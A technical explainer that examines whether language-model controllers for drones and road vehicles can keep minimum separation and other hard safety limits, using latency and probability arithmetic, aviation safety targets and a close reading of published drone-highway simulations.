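# Can language models controlling drones and road vehicles be relied on to keep minimum separation and other hard safety limits?

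## Separation limits and the levels at which a language model can control a vehicle

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a given text piece by piece. Researchers have begun to let such models steer drones and cars. Software describes the traffic around a moving vehicle in words and numbers, and the model's written reply sets the vehicle's next change of speed, lane or waypoint. A model used this way is called an LLM controller. Vehicles that share a road or an air corridor have to keep certain limits, above all a minimum distance from one another, and a model may not keep such a limit just because its instructions mention it.

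A language model can control a drone by choosing its manoeuvres. Once a second, for example, the drone's computer could send the model a short description of nearby traffic, and the model would reply with one of five options: faster, slower, left, right or no change. *Hierarchical and Collaborative LLM-Based Control for Multi-UAV Motion and Communication* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses these five options with up to 40 drones on a five-lane aerial highway. In a later version of the work, *Hierarchical LLM-Driven Control for HAPS-Assisted UAV Networks* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, instead picks each drone's next target position and speed every second. The paper simulates 5 to 30 drones crossing a block of air 1,000 m long, 1,000 m wide and 300 m high, each bound for its own destination, and no two drones may come within 5 m of each other.

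### Minimum separation

Minimum separation is the smallest distance allowed between two vehicles. Write p_i(t) for the position of vehicle i at time t, and D for the minimum. The limit is then

‖p_i(t) − p_j(t)‖ ≥ D, for every pair of different vehicles i and j, at every time t,

where the double bars mean straight-line distance. A fleet of n vehicles contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten drones make 45 pairs and 40 drones make 780, so a fleet four times as large has about seventeen times as many distances to keep. Most of those pairs are far apart at any given moment, and how many need attention depends on crowding. If the corridor grows with the fleet, each drone has about as many close neighbours as before. If more drones enter the same block of air, close pairs multiply roughly with the square of the fleet.

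A separation limit that must hold "at every time" also applies between decisions. The 2026 simulation by Yan and colleagues advances in steps of 0.05 seconds. With 30 drones, there are 435 distances between pairs at each step, or 8,700 per second, compared with 30 replies from the model.

A loss of separation occurs when two vehicles come closer than D, whether or not they touch. For crewed aircraft under instrument flight rules, *Infringements of separation*, a page by the German air traffic control company DFS, gives minima of five nautical miles (about 9 km) horizontally and 300 m vertically. Those distances include a buffer, so an infringement is not by itself dangerous. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) is more serious and has a much smaller threshold. *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's reporting rules, defines it as a possible collision because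 two aircraft came within 500 feet (152 m) of each other, or a crew's report that a collision hazard existed. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026) also ranks NMAC as more severe than loss of separation for air taxis and similar low-altitude traffic.

Drone researchers set their own separation thresholds and sometimes define the events differently. *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (2025), a simulation of urban air traffic, puts loss of separation at 150 m. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) uses a separation standard of 100 m and counts any closer pass as a near mid-air collision (NMAC), so it does not distinguish an NMAC from a loss of separation. An encounter at 120 m is therefore a loss of separation in the urban simulation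 but not an event in the small-drone study. It could be an NMAC under the FAA's distance, and it is 24 times the 5 m gap that Yan and colleagues require. They use the same symbol for their "collision rate" as for a penalty for coming within 5 m, so the rate seems to include losses of separation as well as impacts. Comparing event counts from different studies is of little use unless the thresholds are given with them.

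### Speed caps and handover caps

A speed cap applies to one vehicle at one moment and requires ‖v_i(t)‖ ≤ v_max, where v_i(t) is the velocity of vehicle i. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (Han, Quan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of drone fleet management, lists this condition directly beside the one for minimum distance. The speed cap is easier to enforce in practice, although the two formulas look equally simple. If a model's reply amounts to 23 m/s and the cap is 20 m/s, one line of ordinary code replaces 23 with 20. Apart from the effect of gusts, this enforces the cap without using the positions of the other drones.

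Capping a single number, such as speed, does not ensure separation. BAZL's *Separation minima infringements* (2025), from the Swiss civil aviation office, describes two aircraft that take off one after the other on the same route, with the faster one behind. The gap closes even though each may be flying at an ordinary speed.

Weak braking makes separation harder to keep. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (Sharifi, Zongo and Wei, 2026) simulates two types of delivery drone, and the weaker one, modelled on Amazon's MK30, brakes at 1.02 m/s². Suppose such a drone flies at 20 m/s, 50 m behind another that holds 10 m/s. Slowing to 10 m/s takes the follower almost ten seconds, during which the gap shrinks by 49 m to 1 m. If the minimum separation is 5 m, the follower breaches it despite starting to brake at ten times that distance and well below its top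 speed. This calculation assumes that the drone reacts instantly. Changing lanes might still help if the next lane is free, but that also depends on what other drones do. Two drones in lanes 1 and 3 can both move into an empty lane 2, when either move would have been safe if the other drone had stayed in its lane.

A handover is the switch of a drone's radio link from one station to another. The 2025 paper by Yan and colleagues distinguishes horizontal handovers, between two base stations on the ground, from vertical ones, between the ground and a high-altitude platform, a radio station carried at about 20 km. Switching takes time and sometimes fails, so an operator may want a cap, such as no more than H handovers in ten minutes. Checking or applying this cap requires a record of past switches. A simple counter can enforce it by refusing the next switch, but a drone that used its switches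 too early may then have to stay on a fading link. Neither paper by Yan and colleagues includes such a cap in its formulas. The 2026 version applies a penalty for every switch, and the 2025 version halves the data rate counted for a drone that moves between ground and platform.

### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint must hold at every moment, regardless of the effect on the task. A soft constraint only penalizes violations, so a controller may accept a violation to do better on other goals.

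Yan and colleagues (2026) use the same 5 m limit in both forms. Their problem statement makes it a strict condition on every pair of drones at every step, while their scoring rule deducts 100 points when a drone's nearest neighbour is closer than 5 m. Suppose a drone also earned one point for every second saved. A shortcut that passes a neighbour at 4 m and saves 120 seconds would then gain 20 points overall, and a controller that maximises the score would take it. If the chance of a breach were only one in a hundred, the expected deduction would be one point, so any saving of more than one second would justify the risk.

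A larger penalty makes a planner less likely to break a soft limit, but still allows it to. The drone system in *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) plans its paths with a conventional search program that adds constraint violations to the cost of a path. Violations are weighted much more heavily than other costs, so the chosen path should respect the constraints. But the weights are adjustable, and for a demonstration delivery route across Indiana, the team set them to favour a short path over avoiding bad weather and restricted airspace. That may have been reasonable for a demonstration, but a hard limit would not have allowed it.

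The penalty affects an LLM controller only indirectly. When a drone's weighted score falls below −10, Yan and colleagues' software has the model write a note on what went wrong, stores it, and adds it to later prompts when a similar situation comes up. They do not retrain the model on the score, and the correction comes after the breach. A minimum distance written into a prompt has no stated penalty and no enforcement. Its author may mean it as a hard constraint, but nothing prevents the model from writing the wrong word unless a separate program, a safety filter, checks the reply before the vehicle acts on it.

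### Levels of control

How much harm a wrong word can do depends on where in the vehicle's control system it goes. Four levels are useful here.

Mission planning determines which drone goes where and in what order. In *PEACE* (2026), a drone system that works at this level, an off-the-shelf model writes a structured plan in a single pass, another program carries it out, and an independent safety service checks every motion command. Yuan and colleagues use a model, Phi-4-mini-Instruct, for even less. It extracts the start, the destination and similar details from a pilot's request, such as one to survey all forests within 5 km of Purdue University, and conventional programs do the rest.

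The next level down is the choice of manoeuvre or waypoint, such as accelerating now, moving left or heading for a particular point. Trajectory tracking, the level below that, keeps the vehicle on the chosen course despite wind and drift. Motor control, the lowest level, sets the speed of each rotor on a drone, or the throttle, brake and steering of a car. Yan and colleagues combine the two lowest levels in a fixed program that converts the model's text into rotor speeds 20 times a second.

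Most systems called "LLM controllers" act at the second level. Motor control is too fast for them. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in control systems, puts the time between a model's decisions at seconds to minutes, while the inner control loop runs in milliseconds. Even in "LLM-as-Autopilot", the most autonomous stage of Yuan and colleagues' roadmap, other software moves the control surfaces. A language model that only plans missions leaves second-by-second separation to another system or a person. Sharifi and colleagues note that earlier air-traffic research mostly used language models in this less direct way, as interfaces and reasoning aids.

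Labels for these levels vary, so a system's label is a poor guide to its level of control. *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), a survey, distinguishes high-level task planning, mid-level motion planning and low-level action generation. It defines low-level action generation as producing commands to the hardware, but its examples include models that only pick a robot's next waypoint.

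A separation limit is hard to keep at the second level because the model controls the motion directly enough for one bad choice to use up the gap, but is too slow to correct that choice within the same second. Du and Chan find more generally that the guarantees anyone can offer become weaker as a model is tied more tightly to the fast loop.

### From a text description to an action

An example prompt that Yan and colleagues published in 2025 shows the information the model receives. The prompt first states the task (choose a manoeuvre and a rule for selecting base stations) and the goals (fly fast, avoid collisions, change lanes seldom, keep handovers low). A small table then gives each drone's position along the highway, lane, forward speed and sideways speed, with one row per drone. The next part describes a few earlier situations, with the action taken in each and the score it received,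 some good and one bad. The prompt ends with the permitted answers and their required format.

The model splits this text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and digits. It computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, appends it and repeats until the reply is complete. Ordinary software then looks for the action word and passes it to the flight controls. No dedicated routine in this chain subtracts one position from another and compares the result with D. Any such comparison would have to happen inside the model's text prediction.

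In the published example, the model replies FASTER and explains that the drone is centred in its lane and that the vehicle ahead is slower but leaves room. This explanation does not fit the table, which gives the drone a sideways speed of 1. The prompt's key defines any value other than zero as a lane change. The example shows that a model can misread the table and still give a permitted answer with a fluent reason. A single example cannot establish an error rate, and the supplement does not name the model used here, though it names ChatGPT-4o for a companion example.

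The earlier situations in the prompt are there for in-context learning, which means adapting a model's behaviour through instructions and examples in the prompt, without changing its weights (the numbers it acquired in training). *From Prompts to Protection* (2025), on drones for public safety, describes the method similarly and stresses that it needs no retraining. The method is appealing because an operator can change a limit by editing a sentence. Sharifi and colleagues instead retrained a model, Qwen-Math-7B, on decisions from hand-written traffic rules. Their model chooses whether to accelerate, hold or decelerate, using a description built from records of the drone itself and the two nearest drones ahead. The drones behind are responsible for their own separation from it, which is sensible as long as every drone follows this rule.

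### Knowing the limit, acting on it, showing it

Whether a language model can be relied on to keep a vehicle within a safety limit depends on whether it knows the limit, whether it acts on it every time, and whether anyone can show that it will.

Yan and colleagues say an advantage of language models is that safety constraints, such as a minimum spacing and a maximum handover rate, can be put directly into the decision process. Their example prompt contains neither number. Its instructions are to avoid collisions and minimise handovers, and it gives positions in coarse steps without stating the size of a step in metres. A model with only that information cannot keep a 5 m separation except by luck or general caution, so a breach under such a prompt is weak evidence of what the model would do if the prompt stated the limit.

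To keep a hard limit, a model must act on it consistently. Du and Chan point out that the same prompt can produce different outputs, so a correct reply to one traffic situation does not guarantee the same reply when the situation recurs. A single lapse among thousands of replies violates a hard constraint, whereas an occasional lapse on a soft constraint only lowers average performance.

A record without violations is not enough to show that the model will keep the limit, because it covers only the situations that came up. Du and Chan say the field's central open problem is that control loops containing a language model generally lack formal stability proofs. For drone fleets, Han and colleagues conclude that the language model may interpret, plan and coordinate, but specialised modules must still guarantee that the resulting motion is physically feasible.

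## What calculation shows about delay, repeated decisions and the number of trials needed

Arithmetic alone shows some of what an LLM controller can and cannot do. The simplest case is delay, since a vehicle keeps moving while the model writes its reply.

### Delay and stopping distance

Latency is the time from an observation to the action based on it. Suppose two drones fly straight at each other and both brake to a hover. To stay at least D apart, they must start with a gap of

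D + c·t + c²/(2a),

where c is the closing speed, t the latency and a the combined braking of the two drones. The gap shrinks by c·t before either drone reacts and by c²/(2a) while they brake. If each flies at 20 m/s, c is 40 m/s. With D = 10 m and a = 8 m/s², the drones need 110 m plus another 40 m for every second of latency. That makes 134 m at 0.6 seconds, 212 m at 2.55 seconds and 510 m at 10 seconds.

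The model's reply time is only part of t. A model that decides once a second may have taken its last observation just before a conflict appeared, which can add as much as a second of waiting. With a reply time of 0.6 seconds, latency can therefore reach 1.6 seconds, which means a gap of 174 m.

Braking of 8 m/s² is an optimistic assumption for delivery drones. In the simulation by Sharifi and colleagues, the stronger type brakes at 1.71 m/s² and the weaker at 1.02 m/s². Two of the weaker type flying towards each other at 20 m/s each would need a combined 392 m to brake to a stop, and latency would have to reach almost ten seconds to add as much distance again. A faster model would therefore help such drones little. They need to detect each other early or fly more slowly.

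Drones can sometimes swerve instead of stopping, which takes less room. If both swerve to opposite sides with a combined sideways acceleration of 8 m/s², they can start about 65 m from each other and pass 10 m apart, whereas braking would take 110 m. Each second of latency still adds 40 m. Drones following one another in a lane also need less room because they close more slowly. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, with only the follower braking at 4 m/s², the required gap is 22.5 m plus 10 m for each second of latency.

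A drone can tolerate a slower reply if it can detect other aircraft from farther away. Sharifi and colleagues give their drones sensing ranges of 750 and 1,000 m, so even a 510 m gap would fit within them. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon's drone delivery arm, puts reliable detection of aircraft that do not broadcast their position at less than a kilometre, which leaves seconds to decide. The paper's avoidance manoeuvre takes several more seconds to move the drone its full distance sideways, a few tens of metres. If a light aircraft at 60 m/s met a drone at 20 m/s head-on, they would close a kilometre in 12.5 seconds, and a ten-second reply would use up most of that time.

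Long latency also brings more drones into each decision. If 30 drones were spread at random through the block of air in Yan and colleagues' simulations, a drone in the middle would have on average one other within 134 m, three within 212 m and 23 within 510 m. Most would not be on a collision course, but the model would have to identify those that were, and all of them would move before its answer took effect.

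### Reported latencies

Sharifi and colleagues report the shortest latency, about 0.2 seconds for Qwen-Math-7B to produce a reply capped at ten tokens. They used two desktop graphics cards, and the time grew in proportion to the number of drones and the length of the reply. Ten drones sharing that setup would wait about 2 seconds, which would raise the head-on gap from 118 m to 190 m.

Newer small models are in the same range. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026) reports that Cosmos3-Edge-2B, which is small enough to fit in the memory of an onboard computer, took 0.44 seconds to generate 30 tokens. However, it ran on a data-centre graphics card, and onboard hardware can be much slower. In *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026), one model file ran roughly 12 to 17 times slower on a drone's computer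 than on a Mac.

Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Multi-UAV Navigation in ITNTNs*, estimate that Qwen3.5-9B takes 0.6 seconds to respond when run on the drone. They assume about 25 tokens per second, which limits the reply to about 15 tokens even if reading the prompt takes no time. They estimate 2.55 seconds, including transmission, for the larger Qwen3.5-122B on a high-altitude platform. In their design, that model only balances network load, so its delay does not directly affect spacing. They call putting either model in the fast flight control loop "physically impractical" and use a separately trained network there instead.

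Models reached over the internet are slower, and their delays vary. *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (2026) reports average delays of 1.62 seconds for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 2.42 for GPT-5.1 at a low reasoning setting and 2.80 for GPT-4o, with spikes above 4.7 seconds. A hard safety limit must hold during the spikes too, so planning for the average delay is not enough. Sending data can take even longer, with one small camera image needing about 8 seconds over the field radio in that study. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026), median decision times range from 0.65 to 3.05 seconds, and command round trips add 0.17 to 0.5 seconds. The safety checks in the same system take 0.12 milliseconds, so using a program to check the model's reply adds almost no delay.

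At the slow end, robots in *LLM-Flock* (Li and Zhou, 2025) queried cloud models such as GPT-5 for every step of their motion, and each response could take more than 10 seconds. *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (2026) reports response times of 3.5 seconds for an 11-billion-parameter model on a workstation and 31 seconds on a weaker machine meant to represent a drone's hardware. The model was uncompressed and too large for the weaker machine's graphics memory, so a smaller or compressed model should respond much faster.

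| Model and hardware | Latency | Head-on gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Math-7B, 10 tokens, one drone | about 0.2 s | 118 m |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, 30 tokens, data-centre card | 0.44 s | 128 m |
| Qwen3.5-9B on the drone (estimate) | 0.6 s | 134 m |
| Qwen3.5-122B on a high-altitude platform (estimate) | 2.55 s | 212 m |
| GPT-4o over the internet, average | 2.80 s | 222 m |
| Hosted models, spikes | over 4.7 s | over 298 m |
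| Cloud models in LLM-Flock, slow replies | over 10 s | over 510 m |
| 11B vision-language model, weak hardware | 31 s | 1,350 m |

The gaps are calculated with each drone flying at 20 m/s, D = 10 m, a = 8 m/s² and no waiting between decisions. The latencies depend heavily on hardware and reply length, so none is a lower limit for the models of late 2026.

### What an instruction in the prompt changes

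A fast reply can still be wrong. Before each token, the model gives every possible next token i a score z_i, and standard software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

T is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is. The exponential of a finite score is always above zero, so every token keeps some probability. If the model follows instructions well, a sentence such as "keep at least 10 m from other drones" raises the score of SLOWER and lowers the score of FASTER when another drone is close, perhaps by a great deal. But it cannot reduce the probability of FASTER to zero. With two options and T = 1, an option that trails by 9.2 points still has a chance of about 1 in 10,000, and one that trails by 13.8 points has a chance of about 1 in a million.

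Some systems do cut off unlikely tokens. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* limits Gemini models to at most the 40 most likely tokens, and further to the most likely ones that together hold 95% of the probability. This cut-off ignores safety, so it keeps likely but unsafe manoeuvres and may remove safe but unlikely ones.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the software choose the highest-scoring token every time. This prevents occasional random errors when the model ranks the actions correctly, but makes the error consistent when it ranks them wrongly. For example, if FASTER would lead to a breach and the model gives it a probability of 51% and SLOWER 49%, the drone errs about half the time at T = 1 and every time at T = 0. At either temperature, the limit in the prompt affects the choice only by changing the scores.

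Fixed settings also don't guarantee the same answer on every machine. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* reports that some of a model file's answers changed when it was moved to the drone's computer. One possible cause is small rounding differences, which can reverse the order of two nearly tied scores.

Restricting the reply to a fixed list of actions is stronger, because the software can give every token outside the list a probability of exactly zero. This rules out garbled commands and invented manoeuvres, and also speeding if the list contains only permitted target speeds. It does not rule out a loss of separation, because whether FASTER or "no change" is safe depends on where the other drones are. The retrained model of Sharifi and colleagues has only three actions to choose from and gave the reference answer in 88% of test cases, but its simulated drones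 still had near mid-air collisions. A fixed list can also leave out the manoeuvre needed to avoid a collision. For example, a drone that can only accelerate, hold or decelerate cannot swerve. Excluding unsafe actions requires a safety filter, a program that recomputes the list at every decision from the current positions and speeds.

### Repeated decisions

If each decision fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n decisions is

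1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p = 0.0001, or one failure in 10,000 decisions, and a drone makes one decision per second, it makes 600 decisions in ten minutes and has about a 6% chance of at least one failure. With ten drones, the chance of at least one failure is 45% in ten minutes and 97% in an hour.

These numbers are too pessimistic if a failure means only a bad reply, because the next reply can correct it. Sharifi and colleagues' model was 88% accurate, which implies that about one answer in eight departed from the hand-written rules used to score it. Many such departures are harmless. Depending on the scenario, 52% to 77% of the drones the model controlled finished without a near mid-air collision, whereas hardly any would have if every wrong answer had led to one.

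The independence assumption errs in the other direction, because the traffic looks much the same a second later and whatever misled the model may well mislead it again. Suppose a loss of separation takes three bad replies in a row. With independent errors at p = 0.0001, the chance at any given moment is one in a trillion, and over 6,000 decisions it is about six in a billion. If instead each bad reply is followed by another with probability 0.9, the chance of at least one run of three over the same 6,000 decisions is about 38%. A test that scores replies one by one, without recording how long errors last, could give almost the same error rate for a model that soon corrects its errors and for one that stays wrong until the drones collide.

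Drones that share a model can also make errors at the same time. Sharifi and colleagues report that a prompt format different from the one used in training can partly return their model to its untrained behaviour, in which it gave the reference answer only 27% of the time. A software update that changed the format would affect every drone in the fleet at once.

### What a run of trials without failure can show

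If the failure rate per trial is q, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n such trials is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The upper bound is 26% after 10 trials without a failure, 9.5% after 30, and 0.1% after 3,000. A single failure in a long series raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

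Li and Zhou had no collisions in ten simulated trials with each of three models once a program checked the planned paths. Each result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Pooling the three lowers that limit to 9.5%, but only if all three systems fail equally often. Both limits apply only to the kind of trial that was run, in which ten robots formed a circle. They don't account for other reasons for confidence, such as being able to inspect the checking program's logic.

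Counting decisions instead of trials enlarges the sample less than it seems to. At one decision per second, a ten-minute flight contains 600 decisions, but if errors persist from one decision to the next, those decisions amount to far fewer independent tests.

### Aviation's numerical targets

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets targets of fewer than one mid-air collision per 10 million flight hours where aircraft mainly keep themselves apart, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic control separates them. At one decision per second, 10 million hours contain 36 billion decisions. By the 3/n rule, showing by test flights alone that a system meets the weaker target would take 30 million hours without a collision, or more than three years of non-stop flight by 1,000 drones.

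EASA accepts flight hours as evidence for some lower-risk operations. It gives 3,000 hours as the example for the third of its six assurance levels, and does not consider this method feasible for the top two. Flying 3,000 hours without a loss of control would support a loss-of-control rate below about one per thousand hours.

Designers of collision-avoidance systems need far fewer trials because they start from encounters that are already dangerous. Callari and colleagues define the risk ratio as the number of encounters that end in a collision or unsafe separation when the drone uses the system, divided by the number when it takes no action. A ratio of 0.3 means the system prevents 70% of these outcomes. *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024), from the US university research alliance ASSURE, gives the accepted ratios for aircraft that do not broadcast their position as 0.3 for near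 mid-air collisions and 0.5 for loss of "well clear", a wider buffer. ASSURE combined flight data from 137 pilots with simulations and found that pilots who rely on sight achieve similar ratios across most assumed levels of attentiveness.

Targets also vary by location. A Japanese guideline by the Fukushima Innovation Coast Framework Promotion Organization (2022) lists ratios of 0.66, 0.33 and 0.1 for increasingly risky airspace, though it describes them as indicative.

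Nine clean trials would be enough to put the upper bound below 0.3 if every encounter would certainly have ended in a near mid-air collision without the system. But a ratio of 0.3 is acceptable only because such encounters are rare. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review that defines a near mid-air collision as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, puts the chance that one is an actual collision below 0.1. If we take 0.1 as a cautious value, a system with a ratio of 0.3 turns 100 would-be near mid-air collisions into about three collisions. To meet EASA's weaker target, the drone could run into such a situation only once in about 300,000 flight hours. Route planning and airspace rules have to keep these situations that rare, because the avoidance system acts only after one has begun.

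Simulation can supply the large samples. Under a guide by ASTM (2026), a standards organisation, testers check the component models with flight tests, then calculate the risk ratios from fast simulations. Language models can be tested this way too. Ten thousand simulated encounters with 60 decisions each, at 0.44 seconds per decision, would take about three days on one graphics card. If there were no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate per encounter would be 0.03%. That bound would apply only to the model, prompt and mix of encounters tested.

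No comparable official number exists for encounters between drones. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025) covers small drones that encounter crewed aircraft at most once every four days on average, and leaves thresholds for encounters between drones to future work. EASA also leaves collisions between drones to later revisions, and expects operators of large fleets to have their own method of keeping their drones apart. The crewed-aircraft figures would be a poor substitute. In a busy corridor with 100 conflicts an hour, each of which would otherwise become a near mid-air collision, a risk ratio of 0.3 would still leave 30 near mid-air collisions an hour.

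## Simulated drone highways where the model chooses speed, lane and network link

*Bridging Earth and Space* (2025), a survey of high-altitude platforms, defines aerial highways as corridors set aside for orderly drone traffic. A drone on such a highway needs room around it and a working radio link, and these needs can conflict. Faster flight moves more traffic, but each drone passes base stations more often and so needs more handovers.

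Yan and colleagues have published three versions of a language-model design for this problem, in June 2025, May 2026 and July 2026. The example drone prompt in the June 2025 version omits both the minimum spacing and the handover cap, although Yan and colleagues wrote that instruction following permits "seamless incorporation" of such limits. The scoring formulas, which the paper also prints, could still account for them.

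### The 2025 design

In the June 2025 version, a language model on the high-altitude platform decides which drones may use the platform's radio link. It can move drones to ground stations (offload), bring them back (recall) or change nothing (idle). Each drone has its own language model, which picks one of the five manoeuvres and one of three rules for choosing a station. Rule t1 selects the station with the best data rate after deductions for crowding and switching, and is the only rule that favours the drone's current station. Rule t2 makes no deduction for switching and moves on to the next station if the best one is full. Rule t3 selects the fastest link available at that moment.

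The simulated drones fly at 5 to 20 m/s, and each episode lasts at most 30 steps. The team ran the models on its own hardware using Ollama, a program for running downloadable models. It names Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as the models for its hybrid system, in which a language model flies the drones and a conventional learning program picks the network links. It does not name the models in its two-model system. The work dates from mid-2025, so its results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

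The two-model system needed about 1,500 episodes of collecting scored examples for its prompts to reach its best score, so an operator may not be able to change a limit just by editing a sentence. If the operator raised the minimum separation from 5 m to 10 m, the prompt might still present an earlier pass at 7 m as a good example. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) described an earlier version for road vehicles in *Hybrid LLM-DDQN based Joint Optimization of V2I Communication and Autonomous Driving*. They counted an example as good unless a collision or an early end to the run followed, so a very close pass could become an example to copy.

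### How spacing and handovers enter the score

The scoring formulas do not supply the two missing limits either. A drone's movement score at each step is

w₁ · (v − v_min)/(v_max − v_min) − w₂ · δ − w₃ · χ,

where v is its speed, δ is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise, χ is the number of lane changes so far divided by the elapsed time, and w₁ to w₃ are weights. The distance to other drones does not appear. A drone that passes another at 1 m scores as well as one that stays 100 m away, as long as the simulator records no collision.

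Yan and colleagues also avoid negative reward totals, which limits how heavy the collision penalty can be. Yan, Jaafar and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Multi-UAV Speed Control with Collision Avoidance and Handover-aware Cell Association*, which describes an earlier design without a language model. If scores are negative, a learning program may learn to crash, because a crash ends the episode. With non-negative scores, a drone that collides incurs the penalty and also loses any reward from the remaining steps. It loses 25 steps of reward if it crashes on step 5 of 30, but none if it crashes on the last step. The deterrent therefore weakens as the episode goes on, whereas a hard limit would apply equally at every step.

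The communication score is

w₄ · WR · (1 − min(1, ξ)),

where WR is the data rate after deductions and ξ is the number of handovers so far divided by the elapsed time. Suppose a drone has flown for 20 steps without switching. Its first handover raises ξ to 0.05 and so takes 5% off the score. If the new station offers a data rate 10% higher after deductions, the drone still gains about 4.5%. The formula makes frequent switching expensive, but it never forbids the next handover.

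Adding a cap to the prompt would not have been enough, because the prompt omits the drone's current station and past handovers. It also does not explain the three station rules. In the published reply, the model picks t1 because the good examples used it. That choice is sensible if handovers matter, but different examples could have led the model to t3.

Penalties are common in this field. *A Survey on DRL based UAV Communications and Networking* (2025) describes one study that includes the distances between drones as penalty terms in the reward. It notes that another design, which penalises overlapping radio coverage, cannot completely prevent collisions.

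### Collision rates in the 2025 simulations

Yan and colleagues compared their system with several others using 5 to 40 drones, and averaged the results over the last 200 episodes. The main baseline was a double deep Q-network (DDQN), a program that learns by trial and error how much reward each action is likely to bring. All methods had collision rates below 0.12 at low densities, and the rates rose sharply above 30 drones. They report that their two-model system kept the rate below 0.08 and did up to 21% better than the DDQN. If both figures refer to the same traffic level, the DDQN's rate was about 0.10.

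The paper does not define its collision rate of 0.08. It could mean that 16 of the last 200 episodes had at least one collision, or that about three of 40 drones collided within 30 steps. Either would violate a hard limit, and the rate does not count close passes without a collision.

Beating the DDQN is evidence that the language models made better average choices in this simulator, but it is weak evidence about separation, because the DDQN was not built to guarantee separation either. Yan and colleagues describe it as a program for selecting data rates under limits on buffered data. A simple rule that brakes when the gap ahead gets short would have been a more informative comparison. The simulator already uses a similar rule from road-traffic research, the intelligent driver model, which lowers a vehicle's acceleration as the gap ahead closes. Some of the spacing may come from this formula,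 and the study includes no run with the formula alone.

Total reward cannot replace a collision count. Yan and colleagues report that the reward fell as traffic grew from 5 to 20 drones and then rose again, so above 30 drones reward and collisions increased together.

### An unnecessary handover

The paper's supplement also includes a decision by the platform's model, in this case ChatGPT-4o. The platform has a capacity of 100 Mbps. Four drones use it at 28, 26, 24 and 22 Mbps, and a fifth uses a ground station at 18 Mbps. Under the prompt, the model must keep the load at or below capacity, offload drones when the load exceeds it, recall them when there is room, and minimise handovers.

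The load is exactly 100 Mbps, which is within the limit but leaves no room for another drone. The instructions suggest staying idle. The model instead offloads drone 4, which has the lowest data rate and priority of the four, because a single fluctuation could push the load over capacity. This causes a handover that the capacity limit did not require.

This choice had some basis. Yan and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that the platform should act when demand approaches capacity. One of the good examples in the prompt also shows drone 4 being offloaded at a load of 98 Mbps, with a reward of 1.20, and the model may simply have copied it.

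Algorithm 1, the paper's step-by-step version of the same procedure, offloads a drone only if the load exceeds capacity and otherwise reattaches an eligible one. It has no idle option, so at exactly 100 Mbps it would try to reattach a drone. Drone 5 would raise the load to 118 Mbps, so the algorithm keeps the limit only if "eligible" means that the drone's load fits within the remaining capacity, which the paper does not specify.

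Offloading drone 4 could also start a cycle. The load would fall to 78 Mbps, leaving exactly the 22 Mbps that drone 4 needs. Both the prompt and Algorithm 1 would then favour recalling it, which would bring the load back to 100 Mbps and might lead the model to offload it again. Drone 4 would make two handovers per cycle, even though the platform never exceeded its capacity. If handovers were capped, the drone could soon reach the limit.

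This example illustrates a problem with leaving safety margins to the model's judgement, though one reply can't give an error rate. Extra room under one limit can use up the allowance under another. Ordinary code can set the margin in advance. For example, the platform could offload a drone only when the platform's load exceeds 100 Mbps, and recall one only if the load would stay below 90 Mbps. Drone 4 would then stay on the platform in the printed example, and a drone that did have to leave would not return immediately.

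*xApp Empowered Resource Management for Non-Terrestrial Users in 5G O-RAN Networks* (2026) sets similar conditions for signal quality. A drone normally stays connected to its station while the signal is adequate and has to switch when it is not. It may switch early if another station's signal is better by a set margin. These conditions prevent switches over minor differences in signal but do not cap the number of handovers.

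### Language models in slower loops

In the May 2026 version, Yan and colleagues kept the language model steering the drone but had a DDQN, a reinforcement-learning model, choose the radio link 20 times a second. They argue that radio conditions change too quickly for a language model. On the platform, Qwen3.5-122B makes a decision every 5 seconds. Its revised algorithm does nothing when the load exactly equals capacity.

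Another way to make handover decisions locally is to use a smaller language model. *Semantic-Aware Edge Intelligence for UAV Handover in 6G Networks* (2025) puts MobileBERT, a compact model retrained for the task, on the drone.

By July 2026, Yan and colleagues had taken steering away from the language model too. The DDQN now controls both the rotors and the radio link 20 times a second. Qwen3.5-9B no longer controls the drone directly, but once a second it sets three weights in the DDQN's score, for progress towards the destination, link quality and safety.

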